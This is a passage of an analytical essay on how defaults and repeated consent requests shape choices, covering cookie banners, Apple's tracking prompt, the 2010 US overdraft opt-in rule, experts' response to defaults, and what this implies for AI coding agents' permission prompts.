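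Whether closing a consent banner counts as a refusal can affect privacy choices more than adding a reject button does. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) uses the records of a company that supplies banners to websites. When the company added a one-click "Reject All" button for European visitors, about 20 percent refused. Four months later it added an "X" that counted as a refusal, and the refusal rate rose to about 70 percent before falling to 55 percent. The company also moved the banner to the center of the page and blurred the background, so the "X" may not explain the whole increase. Still, many people evidently wanted the banner gone, and their privacy settings depended on what the company had decided the "X" meant.

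In a 2024 poll of about 1,000 German internet users, described in *Senseful Consense* (2026), 33 percent said they customized their cookie choices. In the American experiment, people customized their choices about 3 percent of the time when all the options were visible. Differences between the countries may explain part of the gap, but people probably also overstate the care they take.

### Reversing the design

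Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, ran two preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. In the first, 228 people in Britain reviewed eight invented news websites, supposedly to judge their visual design. Each site opened with a consent request. The requests covered every combination of three features: a preselected "Agree", a blue "Agree" button, and a "Manage options" step required before refusing.

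Participants agreed 93.8 percent of the time, and only 4 percent of them ever varied their answer. None of the features had a detectable effect, but agreement was already so high that there was almost no room to raise it. Participants agreed just as readily on the site without the features, even though the request offered nothing in return for being tracked.

The second experiment, with 255 new participants, reversed all three features to favor refusal. Agreement fell to 53.2 percent, and 36.1 percent of people varied their answers. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds of refusal, which would raise a refusal rate of 40 percent to about 57 percent. Putting "Agree" behind the extra step multiplied the odds of refusal by about two and a half. The blue button again made no difference.

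Graßl and colleagues think years of banners had trained people to agree, which would explain why designs favoring agreement had no additional effect. But the refusals in the second experiment weren't necessarily more thoughtful. In both experiments, people said that about 40 percent of the time they had not read the request at all. They misremembered 15.3 percent of their answers in the second experiment, compared with 2.6 percent in the first. Some of that increase must be because a person who always agrees has an easy answer to remember. Still, a design that favors refusal seems to steer inattentive people much as the usual design does, but toward a choice that protects them.

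Larger studies partly disagree about visual emphasis. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports that highlighting "Accept" or preselecting boxes substantially raised acceptance in field experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Bielova and colleagues tested six banners on 3,947 people in France and found that highlighting the refusal button had a substantial effect. Two new designs worked even better. One stated the consequences on the buttons ("Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked"), and the other colored the buttons like traffic lights.

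Participants in the French study visited three shopping sites. The first two showed each participant an assigned banner design, and the third showed everyone the same neutral banner. The earlier designs affected people's answers on the third site. That supports the idea of a learned habit, though the session lasted about seven minutes, and a habit built up over years could be much harder to change.

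### One question from Apple

On an iPhone, an app must get permission before it tracks the user across other companies' apps and websites. Apple controls the form of the question, and the user can allow or refuse with one tap. Farronato and colleagues cite industry reports that around 44 percent of users allowed tracking as of 2024. In their own experiment, people accepted all cookies 61 to 65 percent of the time when the banner did not favor any answer.

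This comparison is rough, partly because the two requests concern different data. Farronato and colleagues note that people may consider some phone data, such as location, more sensitive, and that Apple's prompt lists refusal first and uses wording that discourages sharing. The order probably has little effect, since listing "Reject all" first raised refusals by only two points in their experiment. The wording may have more, but they did not test it.

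The larger difference is in what happens after the user answers. An app can show Apple's question only once, and the phone saves the answer whether it is a refusal or a permission. If 56 percent of people refuse, they remain protected unless they change the setting themselves. If the app could instead ask again at every launch, and one in ten of the remaining refusers gave in each time, only about 7 percent of the original users would still be protected after 20 more launches.

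Cookie banners work differently again, because each answer covers only one site. Participants in the American experiment visited about 53 sites a week. If every site showed a banner, then at the rates for the neutral design they would accept on about 32 sites and refuse on only about seven. They would close the banner on about 12 more, which in the United States usually means acceptance. Someone who cares about tracking has to refuse again on every new site, which takes about four seconds longer wherever refusing means going through a settings menu. If every site required that, the extra time would be about three and a half minutes a week.

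### When a protective default lasts

Three things therefore determine whether a protective default survives: the number of requests to waive it, the effort of refusing compared with accepting, and whether the company remembers a refusal. The earlier cost model can show how they combine. Suppose that a user gets N requests, that refusing takes m seconds and accepting takes y, and that one acceptance ends the requests. If the company forgets refusals, keeping the protection costs N·m seconds and giving it up costs y. A user who compares the two keeps the protection only if it is worth more than

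N·m − y

seconds of their time. If the company remembers refusals, N is 1. The table assumes that accepting takes 5 seconds, as does refusing with an equal button, while refusing through a menu takes 9.

| How the company asks | Value at which the protection is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| Once, with equal buttons | Anything above zero |
| Once, with refusal in a menu | 4 seconds |
| 100 times, with equal buttons | 495 seconds |
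| 100 times, with refusal in a menu | 895 seconds |

If a company asks only once and gives both options equal buttons, the user's answer depends only on what they want. When the company keeps asking, a user who mildly prefers the privacy protection is better off giving it up immediately. Equal buttons don't solve this problem, because most of the burden comes from the repeated requests.

Repetition also works on people who aren't calculating. If a user who means to refuse says yes by mistake with probability a at each request, the chance of still having the protection after N requests is

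(1 − a)^N

If users make mistakes in 2 percent of answers, the chance of answering every request without a mistake is 98 percent after one request, 36 percent after 50 and 2 percent after 200. This calculation treats every user and every request alike, which exaggerates the decline. Farronato and colleagues found that acceptance varied much more between people than between websites. Their model sorts users into 45 percent who generally accept, 18 percent who strongly dislike tracking, and 37 percent in between. Those who strongly dislike tracking might refuse hundreds of times, so repeated requests would mostly wear down the users in between.

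Farronato and colleagues showed half of their participants a banner at most every 10 minutes and the other half at most every 60 minutes, and found no significant difference in their choices. More frequent requests didn't make each answer less careful, at least within a week. But when one yes is enough, more requests give more chances for it, even if every answer is as careful as the first. People did become more likely to close banners as the week went on, and by the third day, in the model, closing was more attractive than refusing.

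A company that gains from a yes therefore has a reason to keep asking. In *When Nudges Fail*, which Paul Ohm reviewed in Jotwell in 2013, legal scholar Lauren Willis similarly argues that firms can undermine a protective default when they control how people leave it or how it appears to them. One of her main examples is Do Not Track, a browser setting meant to tell every website that the user refuses tracking. Graßl and colleagues favor a setting of this kind but warn that companies might respond by asking users for exceptions. Without a rule against that, users who had already refused would again face a series of requests.

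Farronato and colleagues estimate that a single choice in the browser would be worth $3.70 a week more to each user than the best banner, mainly because it saves time. This holds even for people who would answer differently on different sites. The estimate depends on valuing seconds at an hourly wage, and it leaves out how one person's data affects other people's privacy. Their best banner shows every option and treats closing it as acceptance. In a later version of the paper, Lin (2026) describes the best default as whatever the majority prefers, which could favor refusal where most people refuse.

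### "Don't ask again" beside a single approval

Agents' permission prompts often let the user approve one command, approve it and have the agent stop asking about that kind of command, or refuse. Only the second answer gives lasting permission. The other two leave the user's protection unchanged, and the agent asks again before the next command of that kind.

Suppose an agent asks to run a certain kind of command ten times a day, and the user has a 1 percent chance of picking "don't ask again" at each prompt. After 20 working days, the chance that the agent still asks is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. A user who judges 99 out of 100 commands individually may therefore still lose the protection. Saving time is another reason to pick "don't ask again". Both kinds of approval take one keystroke, but at 6 seconds a prompt, the standing approval saves 20 minutes over those 200 prompts.

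Saving that time is often right if the grant is narrow, just as a browser setting spares people banners they would always answer the same way. But accepting a cookie banner usually affects only one website, while a grant as broad as the earlier Python example allows nearly anything.

Apple's question is so effective because refusals are remembered, but remembering refusals would do less for agent users. Phone users who want protection say no, whereas agent users who want it usually say yes, because most commands are harmless, and want to be asked again next time. The prompt gives them no way to record that preference, and a "never allow" answer would save only refusals. A closer equivalent to Apple's stored refusal is an answer such as "always ask me about this", which would stop later prompts of that kind from offering standing approval.

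The same applies to Claude Code's offer to approve a command and switch to auto mode. If the offer appears with every command, a user who wants to stay in Manual mode has to decline it dozens of times a day, while accepting it once ends Manual mode for every kind of command.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, think repeated requests suit agents badly in any form. A phone app needs access to a handful of things, but an agent may need many pieces of personal data for one task, and nobody can list them in advance. The team surveyed 205 people about what data they would let an agent share in various situations, then trained a system to predict their answers. It was right 66.9 percent of the time with no record of the person's earlier decisions and 85.1 percent overall. A system like this can learn from refusals as well as approvals,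 so the user wouldn't have to repeat either. But it gets about one decision in seven wrong. At 60 decisions a day, that would be about nine mistakes, some sharing data against the user's wishes and others withholding it needlessly.

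## How banks persuaded customers out of the overdraft default

In 2010, US regulators stopped banks from charging a lucrative overdraft fee unless the customer had agreed to it in advance. This gave banks an unusually strong reason to keep asking, and they set out to get customers to agree.

### The fee and the rule

An overdraft occurs when customers spend more than their account holds and the bank covers the difference. Before 2010, most banks did this automatically for debit card purchases and cash-machine withdrawals, and charged a flat fee each time. Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, reports that in 2006 the median debit card overdraft was about $20 and the median fee was $27. For a customer who repaid within a week, the fee was equivalent to an annual interest rate of more than 7,000 percent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2014), a US agency, calculated a rate of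 17,000 percent for a $34 fee on $24 borrowed for three days.

Many banks would instead cover an overdraft by moving money from a linked savings account for about $5. But most people who overdraw don't expect to, so they don't set up the cheaper arrangement or compare overdraft fees when they choose a bank. In 2006, about 75 percent of customers never overdrew, while the 14 percent who did so at least five times a year paid over 90 percent of the fees.

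Under a Federal Reserve Board rule, a bank could charge an overdraft fee on a cash-machine withdrawal or a one-time debit card purchase only if the customer had opted in to overdraft coverage. The rule took effect on July 1, 2010 for new accounts and on August 15 for existing ones. If a customer has not opted in, banks usually decline the transaction at no charge. The rule did not apply to checks or recurring payments such as rent, which banks could still cover for a fee without asking the customer first. As of 2017, the requirement was in section 1005.17 of Regulation E, the federal rules on electronic payments.

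The Board cited research on automatic enrollment in retirement plans and expected most people to stay in the default. It also expected banks to look for ways around the rule, so it added safeguards. Customers had to take a step to leave the default, such as ticking a box or saying yes to an employee. Banks had to explain the choice in a separate notice, confirm it afterwards with a reminder that the customer could reverse it, and offer the same account terms to people who stayed in the default.

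A customer who opts in to overdraft coverage agrees to it for all later transactions, so opting in works like an agent user's standing grant. CFPB's *Study of Overdraft Programs* (2013) mentions a few banks that instead ask customers each time at the banks' own cash machines, with an on-screen warning that the withdrawal may incur a fee, which is much closer to a permission prompt.

### What the banks did

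Willis reconstructs the banks' campaign from their leaflets and websites, press reports, and surveys by consumer groups. At the industry's request, regulators let banks collect consent before the rule took effect, while customers still had the coverage. Banks could then present opting in as keeping that coverage. "Don't lose your ATM & Debit Card Overdraft Protection," one urged. A bank employee told a reporter that almost everybody agreed when they heard that opting in would leave their account unchanged. Reluctance to give up what they already have usually keeps people at the default, but here it helped banks persuade them to leave it.

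Some banks also presented the start date as a deadline, though customers could opt in at any time afterward. One letter told cardholders that an "immediate response" was needed.

Banks then made it very easy to leave the default. They mailed stamped, addressed cards with a box to tick, added a button to cash-machine screens, and posted employees beside the machines to persuade customers in person. New customers often had to tick yes or no to open an account, which the regulators allowed, and some banks kept existing customers out of online banking until they answered. These customers effectively had to make an active choice instead of being left with the default. Banks controlled how that choice was presented, describing the benefits first and putting "Yes" above "No", which reversed the order on the Board's model form.

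Banks also made staying in the default tiresome. Customers who declined kept getting mail, emails, calls and pop-up screens, and even ticking "no" did not always stop them. In one survey, almost half of the people who had opted in said they did so at least partly to end the marketing. In the earlier model, a customer who spends 20 seconds on each of 50 requests loses about 17 minutes. A frequent overdrafter who opts in to save that time may pay hundreds of dollars a year in fees, but present bias makes opting in tempting.

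As an extra inducement, some banks let customers who opted in cover a purchase by depositing enough money before the end of the day. Willis considers this a plain violation of the requirement to offer everyone the same terms.

### What customers thought they were agreeing to

Willis cites surveys suggesting that many people misunderstood the choice. Nearly two-thirds of those who had opted in said one reason was to avoid bouncing paper checks, which the rule did not affect. Sixty percent wanted to avoid a fee for a declined debit card purchase, although no such fee existed. These answers are direct evidence that people left the default without understanding the choice, because they come from the people who left it. The figures come from the Center for Responsible Lending, which campaigns against overdraft fees, so a neutral survey might have found less confusion.

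Banks sold overdraft coverage under names such as "Courtesy Pay" and "Bounce Protection", and described it as protection from the cost of having transactions denied. One customer said an employee added the coverage without asking, as a favor, during a call about something else.

In a 2012 survey by the Pew Center on the States, over half of the people who said they had paid an overdraft fee on a cash-machine withdrawal or one-time debit card purchase in the past year did not believe they had ever opted in. Willis infers that many customers opted in by accident. Some respondents may instead have misremembered which kind of payment caused the fee, since banks could charge overdraft fees on checks without the customer's consent.

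Even a customer who understood the choice could not easily predict the fees. Suppose someone with $100 in their account makes purchases of $10, $15, $20 and $90 in one day. If the bank processes them in that order, only the last one overdraws the account. If it starts with the largest, the $90 purchase clears and the other three overdraw the account, so at $34 each the fees come to $102 instead of $34. In *Gutierrez v. Wells Fargo* (2010), a federal court in California held that reordering transactions to inflate overdraft fees was fraudulent under state law. The part of the ruling that Willis cites concerns the order of transactions, not whether the banks obtained consent lawfully.

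Consultants also advised banks to concentrate on the minority of customers who paid most of the overdraft fees, and banks phoned these customers at home or approached them in branches. At least one bank offered employees a bonus for each past overdraft user they persuaded to opt in. Much of this information comes from complaints on consumer websites and from individual employees, so it is good evidence that some banks did this but doesn't reliably show how many.

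### Who left the default

The CFPB collected opt-in rates from a group of large banks. The first two rows of the table show the rates at the end of 2011. The other rows show the rates at the end of 2010, grouped by how often the account had run short of money in the first half of that year.

| Accounts | Share opted in |
|---|---|
| All accounts | 16.1% |
| Accounts opened during 2011 | 22.3% |
| No overdrafts or returned payments | 11.3% |
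| 1 to 3 | 27.1% |
| 4 to 10 | 34.6% |
| More than 10 | 44.7% |

These banks hold a large share of US checking deposits but don't represent the whole industry. An association of community banks reported about 60 percent among members that offered the coverage, while another trade group reported 16 percent.

The CFPB thinks new customers opted in more often than existing ones because bank staff could get an answer from them in person when they opened the account. Existing customers who ignored the mail stayed opted out.

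Heavy overdrafters, whom the regulators most wanted to protect, opted in about four times as often as customers with no recent overdrafts. But they were a small group. By a calculation from the CFPB's figures, they held only about 9 percent of the accounts that had opted in by the end of 2010, and about 60 percent of those accounts had not run short of money in the first half of the year.

Willis concludes that the default largely failed. Sarin (2018), in *The Salience Theory of Consumer Financial Regulation*, calls this too pessimistic, because most banks had covered nearly all their customers before the rule, and afterwards only 16 percent of accounts had coverage. They disagree partly about what counts as success. Across all accounts, 84 percent stayed in the default, but 65.6 percent of heavy overdrafters at the two banks with the highest rates left it. The fall in coverage from nearly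 100 percent to 16 percent overstates the default effect, because few banks advertised any way to refuse coverage before the rule.

The large differences in opt-in rates between banks are some of the best evidence that persuasion mattered. At the two banks with the lowest rates, 16.2 percent of heavy overdrafters opted in, about a quarter of the share at the top two. It seems unlikely that the preferences of customers with similar overdraft records differed that much. The comparison is imperfect because some banks barred holders of certain accounts from opting in, and banks' customers differ in other ways. The CFPB says that marketing, customers' preferences or a combination could explain the decision to opt in.

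### What leaving cost

Heavy overdrafters who stayed in the default paid about $450 less in fees in the second half of 2010 than in the first. Part of that drop would have happened anyway, because people tend to do better after an unusually bad six months. Heavy overdrafters who opted in paid $107 less, so the CFPB estimates that the default reduced fees by roughly $350, or 49 percent, over six months. That estimate may still be too high if customers who expected to overdraw more were more likely to opt in.

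More than half of heavy overdrafters at these banks stayed in the default. If the estimate is even roughly right, the rule saved many of them several hundred dollars a year, which is hard to reconcile with Willis's conclusion that it failed dramatically.

Later comparisons also leave the cause unclear. In *Data Point*, another CFPB publication, Bakker, Kelly and colleagues (2014) found that active accounts that had opted in paid $21.61 a month in overdraft and returned-payment fees, compared with $2.98 for the others. They warn that people who overdraw more may be more likely to choose the coverage.

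Low, Nagypál and colleagues (2017) made a fairer comparison in *Data Point* by looking only at frequent overdrafters, who had more than ten overdrafts or returned payments in a year. In this group, the people who had opted in resembled the others in many respects. The median customer who had not opted in had four fewer overdrafts a year and paid 13 fewer fees. At $34 a fee, the median customer who had opted in paid about $440 more a year and got four more transactions through. Fees differed more than overdrafts because customers who haven't opted in still overdraw sometimes, but the bank can't charge them when a one-time card transaction is the cause. Comparing medians can't show what any particular customer would have saved, but it suggests that most of the extra money bought very little.

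### Customers with good reason to opt in

An overdraft fee can still be worth paying. Someone with no other money who needs fuel to get home may choose to pay $34 to have the card accepted. The regulators expected a small group to benefit from occasional coverage. Low and colleagues found that frequent overdrafters tend to have lower credit scores and less available credit, so some of them lack the cheaper alternatives that critics recommend. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, argued in its response to the CFPB's first study that the agency had to weigh access to credit and the benefits of overdrafts before it could find that customers were being harmed.

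The opt-in rates fit this view as well as they fit Willis's. If people know roughly how often they run short, those who run short most often should value coverage most. The 60 percent with no recent overdrafts may also have chosen sensibly, since coverage costs nothing until they use it and one emergency could justify having it.

But surveys and bank records suggest that customers did not opt in mainly for good reasons. In the 2012 survey, over 75 percent of people who had overdrawn in the past year said they would rather have a purchase declined than pay a $35 fee, and 90 percent said they had overdrawn by mistake. Bank records also show that most people had cheaper money available on a credit card or in another account on the day they overdrew. Coverage was most useful in emergencies, but customers who wanted it for that purpose also got it for coffee, because a single opt-in applied to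 every purchase.

Willis concedes that her account can't show who was better off, because someone who opted in just to stop the phone calls may have been glad of the coverage later.

### When a default becomes slippery

Willis draws four conditions from the case. She expects a default to be slippery when

1. a firm opposes it strongly enough to spend money on moving people out,
2. that firm can reach people when they are able to leave,
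3. people find the decision confusing, and
4. people are unsure what they want.

Willis points out that confusion and uncertainty also make defaults sticky. Employees understand their pension options no better than bank customers understand overdrafts, but they stay in automatic enrollment, where their employers and plan providers generally want them. So whether confused people keep or leave a default depends largely on who is talking to them.

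Her best evidence for the first condition is a credit card rule that closely resembles the overdraft rule. Card companies needed a customer's consent before charging a fee for exceeding the credit limit, but other rules also capped the fee, so most companies decided that persuading customers was no longer worth the effort. Sweden's pension system suggests that a firm can draw people out of a default with less access to them than a bank has. The government ran enrollment and put people who made no choice into a cheap default fund, yet private funds advertised heavily, and the most expensive ones were very successful at drawing people out.

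Willis selected these few cases, and she says her list may be incomplete. The first condition has the most support because it separates overdrafts from pensions. The last two have less support because overdrafts and pensions share them.

### The four conditions and agent companies

Banks had to persuade customers out of the overdraft default because they couldn't change it. A company that sells an agent usually sets the approval default itself and can replace an ask-first default it dislikes, as Anthropic did for most Claude Code users in 2026. Willis's conditions therefore apply most directly when someone other than the seller wants the cautious setting, such as a lawmaker, or an employer that starts its staff in an ask-first mode but lets them change it.

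Once a company has chosen a looser default, it can use the same methods to keep people on it. Willis cites telephone companies that sold an optional wiring maintenance plan. The share of customers who bought it was 44 percent when they had to ask for it and over 80 percent when they had to decline it.

Agent companies have a much weaker motive than banks to persuade customers out of a protective default. Accounts with more than ten overdrafts a year paid an average of $380 in overdraft fees, according to Bakker and colleagues, so a bank could afford several phone calls to keep one such customer. An agent company earns no fee when a user approves something careless, and it may lose a customer if the agent deletes a database. It does benefit if fewer approval requests make the product less irritating. If it charges by usage, an agent that never waits for approval can also do more billable work,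 but under a flat subscription extra work adds to the company's costs, so the direction of the incentive depends on the pricing. OpenAI has also behaved differently from the banks, since it recommends asking for approval for most tasks, which is hard to describe as opposition to the default.

Agent companies can reach their users far more easily than banks could reach their customers. A bank had to pay for postage and staff, while an agent company already has the user's attention at every permission prompt and can add an offer to switch modes at almost no cost. The less an offer costs, the less a company has to gain to make it worthwhile, so a company with too little to gain to justify a phone call may still have reason to add a line to a prompt.

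Willis expects bank employees to choose their own overdraft coverage sensibly whatever the marketing, because they understand the product too well to be confused. Programmers similarly understand the commands an agent runs, at least in code they know well, but they know much less about how often approval prompts prevent a serious accident. An office worker whose employer provides a ready-made agent may understand neither.

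**Uncertain preferences.** People with settled preferences resist both defaults and sales pitches. In an experiment that Willis cites, putting part of low-income tax filers' refunds into savings by default made no difference, probably because the filers already had plans for the money. Agent users who are sure they want fewer interruptions would likewise leave an ask-first setting without encouragement. An offer in the prompt is more likely to sway users who want both safety and speed but haven't decided how to trade them off.

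Overdraft customers told surveys that they preferred the protection banks were asking them to give up, but most users of an AI agent may already want fewer approval prompts. A high rate of leaving the default therefore wouldn't by itself show that the company had talked its users out of caution. The company could find out by showing the offer to a random half of users and comparing how many in each half leave the default. It could also ask people in the looser setting whether they chose it and what they think it does. If half of them didn't remember choosing it, or believed the agent still asked before deleting files, the case would be much more like overdrafts.

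Customers who opted in to overdraft coverage gave up having transactions declined for free and got no other safeguard against the fee. A user who moves to automated review still has a safeguard, a model that makes mistakes, though not from fatigue. Automated review is most like a linked savings account, which spares the customer a declined card at a much lower price than overdraft coverage. Bypass mode is more like the overdraft coverage that banks promoted, because it leaves the user with no safeguard against loss. A company that steers users from asking first to automated review is therefore doing something quite different from one that steers them to bypass mode, even if it uses the same button and wording.

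## Whether experts follow defaults

Many bank customers who opted in to overdraft coverage misunderstood what they were agreeing to. Programmers understand the commands an agent proposes far better than those customers understood the coverage, so one might expect them to judge a default on its merits.

Expertise should weaken two of the usual reasons for keeping a default, because an expert needs less effort to work out which option is better and has less reason to treat the default as advice. But an expert can be as rushed as anyone else, or as unaware that a setting exists.

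A rough formula separates these effects. Suppose that a share q of people consider a choice, while the rest keep whatever is preselected. Among those who consider it, a share w follows the default whichever way it is set, because they take it as a guide. The others pick what they would have picked anyway. The default effect is then

(1 − q) + q·w

Expertise lowers w. It may also raise q a little by making the choice easier to think through, but only for people who notice the choice. The table uses invented values of w, 40 percent for novices and 5 percent for experts.

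| Share who consider the choice (q) | Default effect, novices | Default effect, experts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 70 points | 52.5 points |
| 10% | 94 points | 90.5 points |

Expertise makes a large difference when everyone considers the choice and almost none when hardly anyone does.

### Economists buying carbon offsets

The best-known evidence that experts ignore defaults comes from a 2008 conference of environmental economists in Gothenburg. People flying there could offset their flight's carbon emissions when registering online, for €10 from within Europe or €40 from elsewhere. Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues (2011), in *Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option*, randomly varied what the form preselected for 240 of them. The offset was bought by 39.3 percent of people when the form preselected "no", 43.2 percent when it preselected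 the offset, and 46.8 percent when it preselected nothing and people had to choose to finish registering.

The gap between the two defaults was only 3.9 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. Löfgren and colleagues conclude that default effects weaken with experience. Price seems to have mattered more than the default, since 53.2 percent of those flying within Europe paid the €10 price and only 24.4 percent of the others paid the €40 price. The two groups may differ in other ways, though.

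The reported percentages imply that each group had only 74 to 89 people, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −11 to +19 points. This range excludes the 27-point average from the 2019 meta-analysis but still allows for a substantial effect. The paper's confidence intervals, about six points either side of each percentage, are too narrow. They match a calculation that counts all 240 people in every group.

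The experiment also included no novices, so the conclusion about experience depends on comparing these economists with people in other studies, who faced different decisions.

### Physicians writing prescriptions

Physicians train for years to make the decisions they make, and several hospitals have changed the defaults in their prescribing software. *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016) describes a change at the University of Pennsylvania's health system in November 2014. The health system added a checkbox labeled "dispense as written" to its prescription screen, and the software prescribed a generic equivalent unless the physician ticked the box. Penn Medicine, which runs the health system, reports that the share of generics across ten common conditions immediately rose from 75 to over 98 percent.

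An earlier design, which showed generics when a physician searched for a brand and put the brand names behind another tab, had raised generic prescribing by only 5.4 points among internal medicine physicians. Both designs made the generic easier to choose, so the size of a default effect evidently depends on details of the screen as well as on who is using it. Penn Medicine says in *Default Options to Increase Generic Prescribing Rates* that the later increase held two and a half years later, though it credits the increase to the display change instead of the checkbox.

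Other defaults have changed physicians' behavior just as much. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, covers nine changes to hospital defaults, all with reported improvements, though three of the studies had a serious risk of bias. One hospital wanted physicians to order a platelet count after a transfusion. They did so for 7 percent of patients before the count became the default, 59.4 percent while it was, and 7.5 percent after the hospital changed the default back, a pattern that is hard to explain by anything but the default.

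The effect of defaults on opioid prescribing is harder to measure, because US physicians were already prescribing fewer opioids for other reasons. To account for this, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, randomized 36 clinics and emergency departments at a New York medical center. Half kept their existing defaults, typically 30 tablets or a blank field, and half got a default of 10 tablets. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3 to 54.1 percent in the 10-tablet group and from 28.4 to 36.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment, the effect of the default was 7.6 percentage points, about half the 15.8-point rise in the 10-tablet group.

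Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing*, used a model to account for the same trend. They studied a default of 12 tablets, a three-day supply, at two organizations. At an academic practice, the share of prescriptions for three days or less rose from about 12 to 31 percent, and they attribute 11 percentage points of that rise to the default. At a network of community clinics, 44 percent of prescriptions were already that short, and the estimated gain of 7 percentage points could be due to chance.

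The largest effect was on opioid prescriptions after tonsillectomy. At Michigan Medicine, a university hospital, researchers lowered the default from 30 doses to 12 for patients aged 12 to 25. Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2023) report in *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* that the share of prescriptions for exactly 12 doses rose by 45.3 percentage points relative to a comparison group.

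| New default | What the researchers compared it with | Gain in prescriptions that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 doses after tonsillectomy | Another surgical service | 45 points |
| Generic drug | The period before | 23 points |
| 12 tablets, academic practice | The earlier trend | 11 points |
| 10 tablets, any short-acting opioid | Randomly chosen sites | 8 points |
| 12 tablets, community clinics | The earlier trend | 7 points (not significant) |

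The randomized trial has the most reliable design and one of the smallest effects, so some of the larger figures may be inflated. But the defaults also differed in how well they suited the patients. Surgeons already prescribed about the same amount to every tonsillectomy patient, and their new default came from data on what patients had taken. The 10-tablet default applied to every kind of acute pain. Among patients given the most tightly controlled opioids, it led to more repeat prescriptions and slightly more emergency visits, which suggests that some of them needed more than 10 tablets and that physicians who overrode the default may often have been right.

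### What the surgeons noticed

Michigan Medicine deliberately didn't announce its new default of 12 doses. A year later, Chua and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 20 surgeons who could have encountered it, and none recalled noticing it. Ten had written at least one prescription for 12 doses, and several of them wrongly believed the change had not affected them. The interviews covered only one department, and some surgeons could have noticed the number at the time and forgotten it.

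Some surgeons said they took the default as a sign of the right amount. "We're very hardwired to believe Epic," said a resident (a physician in training), referring to the hospital's records software. Another described clicking through the default orders to save time between operations. Trust in the default and saving time could both have influenced the same prescription, so the interviews can't show how much of the 45 points came from each.

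Evidence from a Memphis emergency department suggests that defaults influence senior physicians as well as residents. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) examines prescribing there after the hospital deleted a default of 20 tablets in 2018 and physicians had to enter a number. The average prescription fell from 18.2 tablets to 15.4. Emergency attendings (senior physicians) cut theirs by almost as much as emergency residents, 4.9 tablets compared with 5.1. Surgical attendings cut theirs by 5.3, but surgical residents barely changed. The study had no comparison group, and pressure to prescribe fewer opioids was growing at the time, so removing the default may explain only part of the drop.

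### Why the economists and the physicians differ

The physicians were experts in medicine, but not necessarily in how many tablets a patient needs after going home. They rarely see how many go unused, so the Michigan team had to collect that information. The economists, by contrast, knew what an offset was and could judge whether it was worth €10. Löfgren and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which people judged whether a tennis ball was in or out and relied more on the preselected answer when the call was harder.

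Knowledge of the specific decision may also explain the exception at Penn. Physicians there overrode the generic default in favor of the brand name for about 2 percent of prescriptions for most drugs, but for 22 percent of prescriptions for Synthroid. They had a reason to object to the generic version of this thyroid drug because its hormone levels differ from Synthroid's.

The decisions also differed in frequency. A conference registrant decides about an offset once, while a physician may fill in the quantity field several times a day. Repetition gives people chances to notice a bad default, but it also gets them used to clicking past the field. Small differences in effort also add up. In the software that Ancker and colleagues studied, a prescription that matched the default took 9 keystrokes and any other took 24.

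Workload probably matters too. The economists could register whenever they liked, and the offset affected their own bill, whereas the surgeons wrote prescriptions between operations. In the formula, q was probably close to 1 for the economists and much lower for the surgeons. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same experts the same default under light and heavy workloads.

### How developers treat their settings

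Software developers change settings more readily than most people, but some still don't change them. Koshchenko, Zakharov and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable AI Coding Assistants*, surveyed 56 professional developers with at least three years of experience, 79 percent of whom used AI tools daily. Of the 56, 17.9 percent said they actively customized their assistant's settings, 50 percent changed a few options, and 8.9 percent did not know they could configure an assistant. The remaining respondents, nearly a quarter, apparently knew about the settings but rarely or never changed them.

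These shares come from only 56 people, so the true share of active customizers could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent. The researchers sent 3,000 invitations, and developers who care about settings were probably more likely to answer, so that share may also be lower than the survey suggests.

The survey also asked respondents which of 33 options their tools had. Only 55.4 percent said they had a setting for data retention and privacy. Yet 77 percent used ChatGPT, which lets people control how OpenAI uses their data. At least a fifth of these experienced developers therefore had a privacy setting they didn't know about, and presumably had never changed it from its default. By contrast, 91.1 percent knew they could choose which model to use.

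Koshchenko and colleagues then asked seven of the developers to design their ideal settings screen. All seven wanted to set coding preferences, such as style and language, once per project. Six wanted easy access to the choice of model because they changed it from task to task. None of the 33 options covered when an agent must ask permission, so it is unclear whether developers would set this once per project or change it by task. This matters for safety because developers who set it once per project would miss the chance to tighten it before a risky task.

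### What this predicts for a cautious default

Expert users will probably switch away from an ask-first default when it interrupts work they do often. They have the same reasons to switch as any heavy user, and they need the company's advice less. Time pressure kept the surgeons with their default, but it will probably lead developers to change this one because the interruptions slow them down.

Experts also delegate more, which gives them more to approve. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports about 12 agent actions per instruction in expert sessions and about 5 in novice ones. If each gave 30 instructions a day and one action in five needed approval, an expert would answer 72 prompts a day and a novice would answer 30.

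The same experts are likely to keep defaults that never interrupt them, such as how long a company stores their conversations or which files an agent can read without asking. Displaying a setting probably won't change this. The number 12 appeared on every order, but the surgeons didn't notice it because nothing required them to respond to it.

This prediction could fail if experts find a better way to reduce the interruptions. A developer who knows which commands are harmless can give standing approval to only those commands and have the agent ask about the rest. Experts can do this more safely than novices, so some may keep the ask-first default with such exceptions.

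### Informed leaving and habitual leaving

A developer may switch off prompts after judging that they prevent too little harm to be worth the time, or may do it on every new computer without thinking, much as people close cookie banners. Experts have such habits too. One of ten prescribers interviewed for *Evaluating users' experiences of electronic prescribing systems in relation to patient safety* said that people tend to close on-screen alerts without reading the detail. Ancker and colleagues note that physicians override the large majority of alerts from prescribing software, but also that many of the alerts are poorly targeted, so overriding most of them could be either careless or correct.

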